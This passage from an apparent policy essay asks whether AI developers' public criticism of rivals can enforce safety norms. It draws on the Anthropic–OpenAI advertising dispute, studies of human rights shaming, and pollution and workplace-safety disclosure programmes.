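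Real audiences probably react less strongly than these respondents, who read about one clear violation and heard no reply from the accused country. Bassan-Nygate also compared more than 70 countries and found that people whose governments criticised others more often were somewhat more likely to vote for the incumbent the following year. That link was weak, and other differences between the countries could explain it.

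Still, the experiments help explain why governments keep shaming each other even when it doesn't work. Developers could have the same incentive, so we can't infer from frequent criticism that it is changing anyone's conduct.

### Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would test advertising in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT. On 4 February, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign on that theme (PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*). It made four commercials, including two for the Super Bowl four days later (Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads*, 2026). They had titles such as "Deception" and "Betrayal", and the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a young man asks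 a personal trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, then promotes insoles with a discount code.

None of the commercials named OpenAI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on television that the campaign wasn't about "any other company other than us", but Goldman called it an obvious jab at OpenAI. Leaving out the name let Anthropic deny that it was accusing anyone and avoid stating a specific charge that OpenAI could disprove.

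Anthropic's written case, *Claude is a space to think*, was more careful. The company argued that even advertisements kept separate from a chatbot's answers would encourage a developer to maximise the time people spend with the chatbot, and that advertising tends to expand once a company relies on the revenue. But it accepted that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions", which is hard to reconcile with calling a commercial "Treachery". It also promised to explain itself if it ever had to revisit its own policy.

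Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day in a post on X, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reproduces. He called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's main principle for advertising already ruled out what they showed. He accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people" and wanting to control what people do with AI, and called the company "authoritarian". He then promoted OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, predicting that "Codex is going to win."

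The post illustrates the retaliation that makes developers reluctant to accuse each other. It also shows how hard it can be for an audience to tell a safety argument from a sales pitch, because both companies were making both at once. Disputes on X have no equivalent of the advertising industry bodies that rule on the evidence when a company formally complains that a rival's advertisement is misleading.

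Anthropic seems to have benefited from the dispute. Claude's daily users rose 11% after the Super Bowl, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, according to BNP Paribas data reported by CNBC and quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. OpenAI and Google also advertised during the game, according to EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%*, so advertising there doesn't by itself explain the difference. However, Claude started from a much smaller base.

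Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026) estimated that Claude's downloads in the week of the game were 211% higher than in mid-January, and attributed the increase to the campaign. I doubt the campaign caused the whole increase, because Anthropic had released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, only days before the game. Appfigures also estimated that ChatGPT's downloads fell by just 2%.

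OpenAI didn't back down and launched the advertisements that February. Within 200 days they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

The campaign may have had the less visible effect of making a later change of policy more embarrassing for OpenAI, because Altman had publicly promised that the company would "never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". But OpenAI had already said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, so Anthropic can't take credit for that rule.

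This was a poor test of whether peer criticism can enforce a safety norm, since developers had no settled norm against advertising in chatbots. It is better evidence of why developers criticise each other. As in Bassan-Nygate's experiments, the accuser gained and the target kept doing what it had been criticised for.

### What makes a rival's accusation credible

An accusation is most useful when it rests on a fact that other people can check. When Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI over Grok 4's missing report, readers could look for the report themselves without having to trust either researcher or know their motives.

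Anthropic's commercials offered nothing similar, because they were about what advertising might do to chatbots in future. Some evidence came in October 2026, when OpenAI said that the system that chooses advertisements is separate from the one that writes ChatGPT's answers, although a language model reads the conversation to suggest suitable advertisements (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). If that description is accurate, ChatGPT doesn't work like the trainer with the insoles in Anthropic's commercials.

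Anthropic's written prediction that advertising would expand has held up better. OpenAI has extended ads to more countries and announced a new visual format for them in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). But more advertising doesn't prove that ChatGPT's answers have become worse, and outsiders would struggle to detect a subtle bias in its recommendations.

An accuser is also more convincing if it meets the standard itself. Anthropic met it here because Claude carried no advertisements. If an accuser is hypocritical, the target can easily reply by pointing that out, and the audience has an excuse to ignore the accusation even if it is true.

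An accusation can also be more believable if making it harms the accuser in a way that an insincere accuser would not accept. The millions that Anthropic spent on the commercials don't show that it was sincere, because any company might spend that much to attract customers. Its promise not to show advertisements to its users is better evidence, because advertising can bring in substantial revenue, as OpenAI's $1 billion a year shows. But Anthropic has far fewer users and earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions, so it was giving up much less than OpenAI would have. A developer would be more persuasive if it criticised an important partner, or admitted its own lapse in the same statement.

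Finally, criticism is more believable when several rivals agree. One company's grudge can't easily explain why two competitors make the same complaint, especially if they are usually eager to contradict each other. However, established developers may all benefit when a newcomer does badly. A second accuser also adds very little credibility if it repeats the first one's claim without checking it.

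I would give the checkable fact more weight than the other three combined, because the audience then hardly needs to trust the accuser. But the easiest facts to check, such as a missing system card, are often superficial, and a rival's expertise adds little there. It takes an expert to see that the tests in a published card were too weak to find a dangerous ability. Rival developers employ many of the people who could see this, but most of the audience would have to take their word for it, so their commercial motives hurt their credibility most in these cases.

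### Staff who speak for themselves

Criticism from a rival's researcher can be easier to believe than criticism from the rival itself. An individual researcher gains little if the criticised company loses a customer. Researchers also risk offending a potential employer, and other specialists will notice their factual errors. When rivals avoid criticising each other, an employee can sometimes break the silence by saying what the employer would rather not say officially.

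But staff aren't disinterested, since many own valuable shares in their employer. They also can't commit their employer to anything. If a researcher demands that every developer publish its system cards on time, the researcher's own company can be late the following month without breaking a promise.

An employee's criticism of a rival can quickly gain the support of company leadership. During the Super Bowl, Daniel Steigman, who worked on Codex at OpenAI, wrote on X that he preferred "OpenAI's positive outlook on AI over Anthropic's negative one". Goldman reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted this and added that it reflected "a fundamental difference" between the companies.

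A company could also encourage its staff to attack a competitor while keeping its official account polite. Readers usually can't tell whether this has happened, but they can look at what the critic has said about their own employer. A researcher who has publicly criticised their employer for breaking the same norm is much harder to dismiss as its mouthpiece.

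## What shaming governments over human rights has achieved

The target of an accusation may not change its behaviour even if the audience believes the accusation. The best evidence on whether targets change comes from research on human rights. Campaigners, journalists and the United Nations have spent decades naming and shaming governments, which means publicising a breach of a norm so that others will penalise the violator. Political scientists have compared this criticism with yearly records of how the governments behaved afterwards.

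### More political rights, but no less torture

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical study of the subject. It covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and used three sources of criticism: press releases and reports by Amnesty International, articles in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. It scored each country from 0 to 3 each year by how many of these sources criticised it.

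Hafner-Burton then looked at two measures of conduct, usually a year later. One rated "political terror" from 0 to 8, combining killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The other rated abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections, from 0 to 6. The analysis allowed for each country's previous record, wealth, population, wars, type of government and human rights treaties.

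Governments did not generally reduce terror after criticism, and some kinds of terror increased. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise in torture of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2. Political rights, however, tended to improve. Neither democracies nor countries that had ratified the relevant treaties responded better than others.

Both of these effects were small. In the main analysis, the improvement in political rights was too small to distinguish from chance, though it was clearer in some regions and three years after the criticism. Going from the least Amnesty coverage in the data to the most was associated with an increase in terror of only about 0.1 on the eight-point scale the following year. The study gives good reason to doubt that criticism stopped governments from torturing people, but it is much weaker evidence that criticism made them torture more.

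Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the pattern. A government can pass an election law fairly quickly, but it may have little control over the police officers and prison guards who abuse people. Other governments have that control but choose not to use it. They adopt a reform that foreigners can see, then use violence to keep it from threatening them.

Nigeria had both problems in turn. General Sani Abacha seized power in 1993, and two years later his regime hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners. As condemnation grew, Abacha released a video and a book called "Not in Our Character", which blamed foreign propaganda for Nigeria's image. He also held local elections, while his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from voting. A later president, Olusegun Obasanjo, made real political reforms, but ethnic and local fighting killed almost 1,000 people within a few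 months of the transition. Both periods appear in Hafner-Burton's data as better political rights alongside continuing terror, so her statistics cannot distinguish a leader who is cheating from one who has lost control.

### Substitution and cosmetic compliance

Abacha's elections were cosmetic compliance because they looked democratic but didn't let people vote freely. The violence that accompanied them was substitution, in which a target improves the behavior its critics are watching and compensates by behaving worse in other ways. Substitution is easiest when the worse behavior is hidden, although Abacha's critics could see much of his violence.

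An AI developer could do the same thing without meaning any harm. Suppose rivals criticise it for publishing system cards late, and it reassigns five of its twenty model testers to write them. The cards now come out on time, but the tests they describe are weaker. Counting punctual cards would make the criticism look successful, even though the models had become more dangerous.

The earlier made-up figures show why cosmetic compliance is tempting. The developer lost 20 by publishing a proper system card and 32 on average by publishing nothing. Now suppose it can publish a hollow card at a loss of 4. If someone exposes the card as hollow, the developer loses another 50 through the audience's reaction, and it gets no goodwill for defiance because it was pretending to comply. With a 20% chance of exposure, the average loss from a hollow card is 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 14, the smallest of the three. The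 developer will publish a proper card only if the chance of exposure is above 32%, and criticism of missing cards does not raise that chance.

### Critics need allies

In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis (2012) asked whether criticism works better when others join in. They used Reuters news reports to track public criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations, such as Human Rights Watch's demand for action by the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. The data covered about 130 states from 1992 to 2004. They also recorded how many rights organisations were present in each country, and how often other governments, international bodies and individuals abroad put pressure on it.

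Criticism by rights organisations had no effect on its own. But governments treated people better after criticism if the country had many local rights groups or if outsiders joined in, and the effect was stronger when both were true. *Shaming and blaming*, the researchers' own summary published by OpenGlobalRights, reports that outside pressure mattered more. With enough of it, conditions were likely to improve even in countries with no local rights groups.

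Like a rights organisation, a rival AI developer has no authority over those it criticises. If the comparison holds, its criticism will achieve little until a regulator or a large customer takes it up. However, outsiders may prefer to join campaigns that already look likely to succeed. If they do, Murdie and Davis's results overstate how much outside support helps, because some targets were already about to give way.

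Criticism may also work better when it tells people something new. Greenberg (2018), in *Is Talk Cheap?*, a review of this research, describes a study in which Hendrix and Wong found that shaming reduced abuses in autocracies but not in democracies. They suggest that a free press has usually exposed a democracy's abuses already, so its government has taken the bad publicity into account, while an autocrat may have been relying on secrecy. Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012), in *Makers and Shapers*, similarly argue that worsening abuse alone does not make citizens of repressive countries think worse of their government's record, because they need rights organisations to tell them about it.

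The most encouraging results concern mass killing. In *J'Accuse!*, Krain (2012) examined genocides and politicides (mass killings of people for their political allegiance) under way between 1976 and 2008. Criticism by Amnesty, the Western media and the UN Commission on Human Rights was associated with less severe killing. But Greenberg notes that Krain found no such effect on the broader measures of torture, killing and imprisonment. Governments may find mass killing harder to excuse than routine torture, and it is more likely to bring sanctions or foreign troops.

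Even for mass killing, the effect of shaming may be small and limited to certain cases. A study summarised by Peace Science Digest found that shaming helped only in politicides. In a hypothetical case, one Amnesty report raised the chance that the killing would become less severe from 63% to 66.5%. An increase of that size would easily justify writing a report when thousands of lives are at stake, but it would be a weak reason to press an AI developer to publish a system card.

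The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's review of the field, *Naming and shaming*, covers 23 reports on mass atrocities and closely related harms. It found mixed results and little evidence on what makes shaming effective. An earlier version, *The Effect of Naming And Shaming on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes*, found moderate or strong evidence for only one factor: shaming worked better when an intergovernmental organisation did it.

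### What a bad reputation costs a country

Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2016), in *Human Rights, NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, tested whether shamed governments lose trade, using data from 1990 to 2008. They checked whether abusive countries exported less than predicted by gravity models, which estimate trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them.

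Abuse alone did not reduce a country's exports. It reduced them more as rights organisations drew more attention to it, but only exports to importers that respected human rights themselves. Equally abusive importers bought as much as before. In the earlier inequality, publicity raised s, the share of the audience that acts, but s stayed near zero among those who did not share the norm.

Shaming also affects other flows of money. *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?* (Kinzelbach and Lehmann) reviews evidence that criticism by international campaign groups reduced foreign investment in developing countries. Aid from international bodies also fell after the UN condemned a government, but aid from individual governments did not, and friendly donors sometimes made up the shortfall. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that the activities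 of rights organisations made sanctions against repressive governments more likely, largely because the organisations supplied information.

These studies show that publicity can be expensive for the target, but not that the expense changes its behaviour. The political scientist James Franklin studied some 850 condemnations of Latin American governments between 1981 and 1995. Kinzelbach and Lehmann report that the governments reduced repression afterwards only if they were economically vulnerable, notably because they depended on foreign aid and investment. But Murdie and Davis found that criticism worked on economically strong and weak states alike. Governments may care about their reputation even when they have no money at stake, or Latin America in those years may have been unusual.

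Critics can lose money too. After Sweden's foreign minister, Margot Wallström, denounced the flogging of a Saudi blogger, the Saudi government lobbied to stop her from addressing the Arab League, and Sweden cancelled an arms agreement worth $160 million a year. Researchers in Göttingen found that countries exported less to China after their leaders received the Dalai Lama, although trade recovered within two years. An audience may do nothing if punishing a violator means giving up something valuable.

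### Why the effect is hard to measure

Critics tend to target governments with worse human rights records, and those governments may be the least likely to improve. Because of this pattern, which researchers call selection, simply comparing shamed governments with others can make shaming look useless or harmful, just as comparing hospital patients with everyone else would make hospitals look dangerous.

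Criticism depends on more than the severity of abuses, which makes the problem harder to correct. Only three of the ten countries Amnesty criticised most in 2000 were among the eleven with the worst possible score for political terror. The other seven included Chile, the United Kingdom and the United States. Amnesty wrote more about powerful countries and those whose abuses involved Western governments.

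Hafner-Burton tried to correct for selection by using facts about a country that should affect how much criticism it gets without directly affecting how much it represses people. These included the size of its armed forces and how often it missed votes in the UN General Assembly. The method depends on that assumption, and a large army could well make repression easier. These facts also predicted criticism only weakly in the analysis of terror, which Hafner-Burton warns readers to treat with particular caution. The estimate was too imprecise to show whether criticism increased terror, reduced it or had no effect.

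When the UN set up the Universal Periodic Review, it drew lots to decide the order in which states would be reviewed, so a state's record had no influence on whether its turn came early or late. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, could therefore compare states whose reviews differed in timing only by chance.

The reviews led states to grant more amnesties to opposition figures and put more of their own officials on trial for abuses. But states also set up fewer truth commissions, which might have uncovered unknown crimes. Schmidt argues that governments were trying to look compliant while making it harder to catch them in future. Some of the compliance was real, since an amnesty can free a prisoner. But the reviews neither improved nor worsened states' overall respect for human rights.

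This is the strongest evidence in the field that scrutiny changes what governments do. Its value for judging public shaming is limited, because every state gets reviewed eventually and the lottery tested only the timing of routine scrutiny. A campaign against a single offender might have a larger effect or provoke more resistance.

A second difficulty is that criticism can make abuse more visible. The people who produce the terror scores base them on annual reports by Amnesty and the US State Department. If Amnesty sends more researchers to a country, it may publish more criticism and also find more torture, even if the police torture no more people than before. Kinzelbach and Lehmann warn that Hafner-Burton's data may be circular.

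Monitors' standards have also risen over the years. Greenberg describes work by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, who found that monitors now look harder for abuse and count more acts as abuse. The raw scores suggest that the world's governments have become more abusive, but Fariss's corrected scores show an improvement. Greenberg argues that this bias hides progress, so studies that found benefits from shaming may have underestimated them.

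AI safety has the same problem. The four intrusions that Anthropic disclosed could mean that its models were unusually dangerous or that the company searched unusually hard for them. If rivals and journalists criticise only what a developer discloses, they give every developer a reason to disclose less.

Thirdly, other pressures usually accompany criticism. In September 2009, security forces in Guinea killed more than 150 people at a protest in a stadium. American officials publicly blamed the junta's leader, Moussa Dadis Camara, and France and the UN secretary-general also condemned him. The European Union and African organisations imposed sanctions, and the International Criminal Court began to investigate. That December, Camara was injured in an assassination attempt and went abroad for treatment. Guinea held elections the following year. The Holocaust Memorial Museum uses Guinea to illustrate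 shaming, but the assassination attempt alone could explain why Camara left.

### Governments that never needed shaming

All these methods miss governments that decide against torture because they fear exposure, since critics then have nothing to condemn. The governments that do get criticised have mostly decided already that they can tolerate it. Kaire (2024) argues in *Get the word out* that researchers have therefore missed many of the successes of shaming.

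Mexico's response to the Zapatista rebellion of 1994 shows what success might look like. The army had surrounded the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group, and many people expected a massacre. But journalists and campaigners around the world were watching, and the government, which had often crushed dissent before, chose to negotiate.

To find such cases, Kaire measured how closely the world monitored each country between 1976 and 2017, whether or not anyone then condemned it. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool*, which summarises the study, reports that monitoring cut the chance of new abuses by 30% in many countries, but that actual shaming had no effect. Torture was about 60% less common at very high levels of monitoring than at very low ones. The difference was just as large for methods of torture designed to escape detection, which is some evidence that governments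 didn't just switch to methods that are harder to detect.

Countries with many journalists and rights groups differ from others in many ways, and a government that doesn't plan to torture anyone has less reason to keep them out. Kaire's figures may therefore overstate the effect of monitoring. Researchers are also most likely to miss torture that is hidden. Still, the argument fits the inequality, in which a developer may comply just because it expects criticism, though the threat depends on critics sometimes carrying it out.

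### Which lessons apply to AI developers

Some of the conditions that helped shaming work on governments are easy to find in the AI industry, but others are missing:

| Shaming worked better when | Evidence | Does this apply to AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful outsiders joined in | Murdie and Davis | Yes. Regulators and large customers could do this |
| The country had many local rights groups | Murdie and Davis | Partly. Staff can apply pressure from inside, but the company pays them |
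| The target needed foreign money | Franklin, for Latin America | Yes, if customers or investors care about the norm |
| The target had been hiding its conduct | Hendrix and Wong, for autocracies | Yes for weak tests, but not for missing system cards |
| An intergovernmental body did the shaming | US Holocaust Memorial Museum | No. A rival is a much less neutral critic |
| The abuse was extreme | Krain | Rarely. Most breaches of safety norms have no visible victims |

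Schmidt's results suggest that review also works better when leaders can act quickly. States responded more when courts placed fewer limits on their leaders, who could then order an amnesty or a trial without delay. An AI company's chief executive can usually order staff to publish a system card within days, so companies have less excuse than Obasanjo's government did for failing to comply. They have a better excuse when a norm demands a result, because an executive can't get a model that resists every attempt at misuse by ordering one if the researchers don't know how to build it.

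The worst risk of shaming governments, that they respond with violence, mostly disappears with companies. Hafner-Burton found that some leaders turned to violence when criticism encouraged their domestic opponents and threatened their hold on power. A company has no territory, police or prisons. It can dismiss an employee who complains, but that employee can take valuable skills to a competitor. Few of Abacha's critics could leave Nigeria so easily. A company also has no electorate to rally against foreign interference, although it may find politicians who will take its side.

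Competition makes companies both easier and harder to influence. Customers can switch AI models much faster than an importer can replace a foreign supplier, so a developer could quickly lose a lot of business. But in the trade study, buyers punished abuse only if they respected the norm themselves, and business customers seem to choose AI models mostly for their abilities. Competition also makes some norms harder to follow. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to the rival that demanded the delay, whereas a government that stops torturing people does not usually lose its citizens to a neighbour that continues.

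Kinzelbach and Lehmann report that human rights activists say shaming works best when the violation, the violator and the remedy are all clear. A missing system card meets all three conditions. *For better or worse* (2021) argues that mixing criticism with credit for progress helps governments see how to meet their obligations. Competitors are badly placed to do this, because praising a rival's safety work could cost them sales.

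Substitution and cosmetic compliance are probably greater dangers with AI developers than with governments, because outsiders have a harder time detecting them. Human rights investigators can often interview torture survivors or the families of those who died. But if a company badly designs its test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, nobody outside the company experiences the test, so investigators have no comparable witnesses to interview.

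## What publicity has done to polluters, unsafe workplaces and climate pledges

Like the users of an AI model, a factory's neighbours may face a hazard that only the company can measure. Since the 1980s, regulators in several countries have published the measurements, or the names of the worst offenders, hoping that companies would clean up. The studies in this section mostly concern firms, so they are a closer guide to the AI industry than the research on human rights. Their results are also more encouraging, except for those on climate pledges.

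### The US Toxics Release Inventory

A US law of 1986 created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of industrial pollution. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they released into the air, water and soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the figures. The inventory doesn't limit what a factory may release. It began with just over 300 chemicals and later covered 581, according to *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

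The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies with higher releases. Hamilton also found that on the day the figures came out, the average company in the inventory lost $4.1 million more in value than movements in the wider market would have predicted.

*Can Capital Markets Create Incentives for Pollution Control?* (Lanoie, Laplante and Roy, 1997) gives more detail on these results. Share prices in the sample of 436 companies fell by an average of only 0.2% to 0.3%, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. Each additional chemical a company reported was associated with a further loss of $236,000. Metals companies lost less than others, presumably because investors already considered them heavy polluters.

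Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell furthest when the data came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. The obvious explanation is that the falling share price pushed managers to act, but investors may instead have sold the shares of companies that they already expected to spend heavily on pollution control. In that case, the expected clean-up caused the fall in price.

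Four years later, one of the two researchers was confident that the inventory had led companies to pollute less, but still unsure how. In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, Cohen (2001) warned that we can't expect other disclosure schemes to succeed until we know why this one did. Cohen cited several studies of spills and prosecutions in which share prices fell by roughly what investors expected the company to pay in penalties and clean-up costs, with no extra loss from a damaged reputation.

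Another study of environmental violations, summarised by the asset manager Mirova, found that lost reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall in share value, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same researchers had found that lost reputation made up more than 90% of the penalty for fraud. Fraud hurts people who trade with the company and can take their business elsewhere, while pollution mostly hurts people who were never its customers. A badly designed test for biological-weapons risk would also mostly hurt people who aren't the developer's customers, so the damage to its reputation probably wouldn't lower its share price much.

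Pressure on polluters may have come from other audiences. Cohen describes a study that found pollution fell more in states where more people belonged to environmental organisations. Sanders found that additional data changed what people believed about pollution near their homes, although earlier research had suggested that households ignored the inventory.

Many managers also told Cohen that they watched their competitors' figures closely to see where their own company ranked. Managers who hate being near the bottom have a reason to cut emissions even if no customer ever opens the database. AI developers may feel the same rivalry, but they can only rank themselves on tests that they all run and report in the same way.

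### Reductions that the air monitors missed

Companies in the inventory estimate their own releases, so a company can report lower releases without polluting less. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors. Plants had reported large drops in air emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops.

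They also looked at the first digit of each reported figure. In many natural collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Where the monitors' readings showed this kind of steady decline from 1 to 9, honest reports from the plants should have shown it too. The plants' reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not show it.

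Together, the two tests give good reason to distrust the reported reductions in at least some chemicals, though neither proves that anyone lied. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories, and a manager who rounds a rough guess would also disturb the pattern of digits. Still, any study that relies on the reported reductions may overstate what publicity achieved. That includes Konar and Cohen's, since the companies that had just lost the most value had the most to gain from reporting lower emissions.

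Errors can also make companies look worse. The news organisation ProPublica found what seemed to be dangerous emissions that regulators had ignored, then discovered that none of it was true. To catch mistakes, the EPA contacts some facilities every year, including those that report the largest changes from the year before. An AI developer could publicly question a suspicious figure in a rival's system card, but the rival wouldn't have to answer.

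A company can also report accurately and still mislead people. Cohen points out that the inventory measures quantities, and readers can learn little about danger from these unless they know how hazardous each chemical is. A company near the top of the list could turn a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier, and its own figures would fall while total pollution stayed the same. Or it could work on reducing a small release of a chemical known to cause cancer and put off reducing a much larger release that attracts less attention.

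### Indonesia's colour ratings

Indonesia's environmental agency had too few staff to control a powerful industry when it launched its pollution rating programme, PROPER, in June 1995. The agency gave each factory a colour for how it handled water pollution:

- **Black:** almost no effort to control pollution.
- **Red:** some effort, but below the legal standard.
- **Blue:** met the legal standard.
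- **Green:** did significantly better than the law required.
- **Gold:** met international standards of excellence. No factory earned this rating in the programme's first three years.

The agency first told 187 factories their ratings privately and warned them that it would publish ratings in December. They therefore had six months to improve before the public found out. García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, give the later ratings of 168 of these early entrants:

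| Rating in June 1995 | Factories | Better by December 1995 | Worse by December 1995 | Better by July 1997 | Worse by July 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Red | 103 | 27 | 1 | 41 | 3 |
| Blue | 55 | 1 | 17 | 5 | 16 |
| Green | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Chance would produce some of this pattern, because a factory that had an unusually bad month in one round would tend to do better in the next, and one that had an unusually good month would tend to do worse. But the number of factories meeting the legal standard also rose from 59 to 88 in two years, which is hard to explain by chance.

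To estimate how much of the improvement PROPER caused, García López and colleagues compared waste water from participating factories with that from factories outside the programme between 1993 and 1997. They used two standard measures of how much oxygen the pollution would consume in a river. At factories with poor records, pollution fell by about a sixth soon after they joined and by about a third in total. Factories with good records did not respond at first, and their later improvement disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

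The first drop came during the six months of private warning, so the threat of publicity was enough to start the clean-up. The official who conceived PROPER had expected bad publicity to work better than praise because of Indonesia's strong taboo against losing face. There are other possible explanations for the response. A factory that has never tried to control its pollution can usually make cheap changes that a cleaner one has already made. The agency also gave each factory a one-page checklist, which some managers said had alerted them to problems, so part of the response may have been to useful advice.

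The measurements had weaknesses too. PROPER rated the concentration of pollution, so a factory could improve its score by adding water. Flows at 44 of the factories with poor records rose by about 10%, though increased production may explain some of that. If concentration fell by 32% while flow rose by 10%, total pollution fell by about 25% (0.68 × 1.10 = 0.75), so dilution could explain only part of the improvement. Factories' own readings on one of the two measures were also lower than the agency's, by 13% at factories with poor records and 24% at those with good ones.

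AI developers could copy the private warning. A developer that finds a gap in a rival's system card could write to the rival and say when it will publish the criticism. The rival could then fix the card without appearing to give in to a competitor. But the rival would have to believe the threat, and it would have less reason to do so than the Indonesian factories, which were warned by a government agency that had already graded them.

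Some of the gains were lost during the Asian financial crisis. The number of these factories that met the standard fell back to 76 by June 1998, and then the programme collapsed. Indonesia later revived it. Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure* says low ratings led to legal enforcement as well as public pressure, so it would be harder to tell which of the two was working in that form of the scheme.

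### Publicity against fines in British Columbia

In July 1990 the environment ministry of British Columbia, Canada, began publishing a list of polluters twice a year. It also continued to prosecute polluters, so researchers could compare the effects of publicity and punishment. *Incentives for Pollution Control* (Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante, 1999), an early version of a 2002 article, compared them at 15 pulp and paper plants from 1987 to 1996.

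When a plant appeared on the list as out of compliance, its oxygen-consuming pollution fell by about 1,100 kilograms a day, or 11% of the average plant's emissions. Suspended solids, the other pollutant in the study, fell by about 14%. Prosecutions had no measurable effect. Fines slightly improved compliance, but only for oxygen-consuming pollution. Doubling the average fine would have reduced a plant's emissions by 1.3% of what its permit allowed, while one more appearance on the list would have reduced them by 6.3%.

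The study compared publicity with very weak fines. The 15 plants faced 126 prosecutions in ten years, but only 17 led to a fine, totalling C$582,400. The province's pulp and paper industry produced about C$4 billion worth of goods in 1992 alone. Foulon and colleagues concluded only that the lists could have had a stronger effect than the fines "as they were applied".

New rules cut pollution more than either. The province tightened its pollution standards at the end of 1990 and raised the maximum fine from C$50,000 to C$3 million. When the new standards took effect at a plant, its oxygen-consuming pollution fell by between 36% and 43% of the average, about three or four times the effect of being listed.

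The ministry's list originally had a second category for plants "of concern". Some of these plants were obeying their permits, and companies complained that the ministry's criteria were subjective and varied between regional offices. Being listed in this category had almost no measurable effect on pollution, and the ministry dropped the category in 1994. A rival that calls a developer's testing "inadequate" without pointing to a broken rule is making a similar accusation.

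Fifteen plants is a small sample, and all but one appeared on a list at some point, which left almost no plants for comparison. The ministry also tended to list plants after a bad spell, when they were likely to improve anyway. Foulon and colleagues allowed for each plant's pollution in the previous year, but this only partly corrects the problem. Two plants appeared on seven of the study's thirteen lists, so some companies evidently got used to being listed.

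It isn't clear whose reaction the plants feared. Lanoie and colleagues looked at 19 companies on the first five lists and found no general fall in their share prices. The exceptions were companies that appeared more than once on the second list, whose shares fell about 1% the following day. Perhaps investors reacted only to a repeated signal.

Lanoie and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak reaction. The lists didn't rank companies, and the ministry left out some violators, so investors couldn't assume that an unlisted company was clean. Investors may also have doubted that the government would do anything. In the United States, a company's share price fell by an average of 1.2% when it faced an environmental lawsuit. In Canada, investors reacted only when a court found the company guilty.

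### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examines how publicity affected companies that were not named, whereas the studies discussed so far cover those that were. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, decided to issue a press release whenever it fined an employer more than $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not announce the policy.

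A factory fined $41,000 had probably broken about as many rules as one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson therefore compared later inspections at factories near those fined just above the threshold with inspections at factories near those fined just below it. Employers didn't know about the threshold, so they had no reason to negotiate their fines below it, and Johnson found no sign that fines bunched on either side.

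In Johnson's 2017 draft, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres of a fined employer if the fine was just above OSHA's threshold for issuing a press release. However, OSHA followed its own rule loosely, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The estimated effect of an actual press release is therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% fall from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36.

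The improvement lasted at least three years. It shrank with distance, to about 36% within ten kilometres and 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Workplaces in other sectors didn't change, even if they were next door.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This number depends heavily on which workplaces are included. The 2017 draft estimated 40 or more, but it included only workplaces within five kilometres and noted that the estimate was probably too low.

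Injuries fell too, though one of the draft's figures is hard to take literally. Accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital were 47% rarer among neighbours of employers just above the threshold than among neighbours of those just below it. Crossing the threshold produced only about one extra press release for every four employers, so if the releases caused the whole difference, each would have had to prevent more accidents than would otherwise have happened nearby. Such accidents are rare, so chance probably exaggerated the effect.

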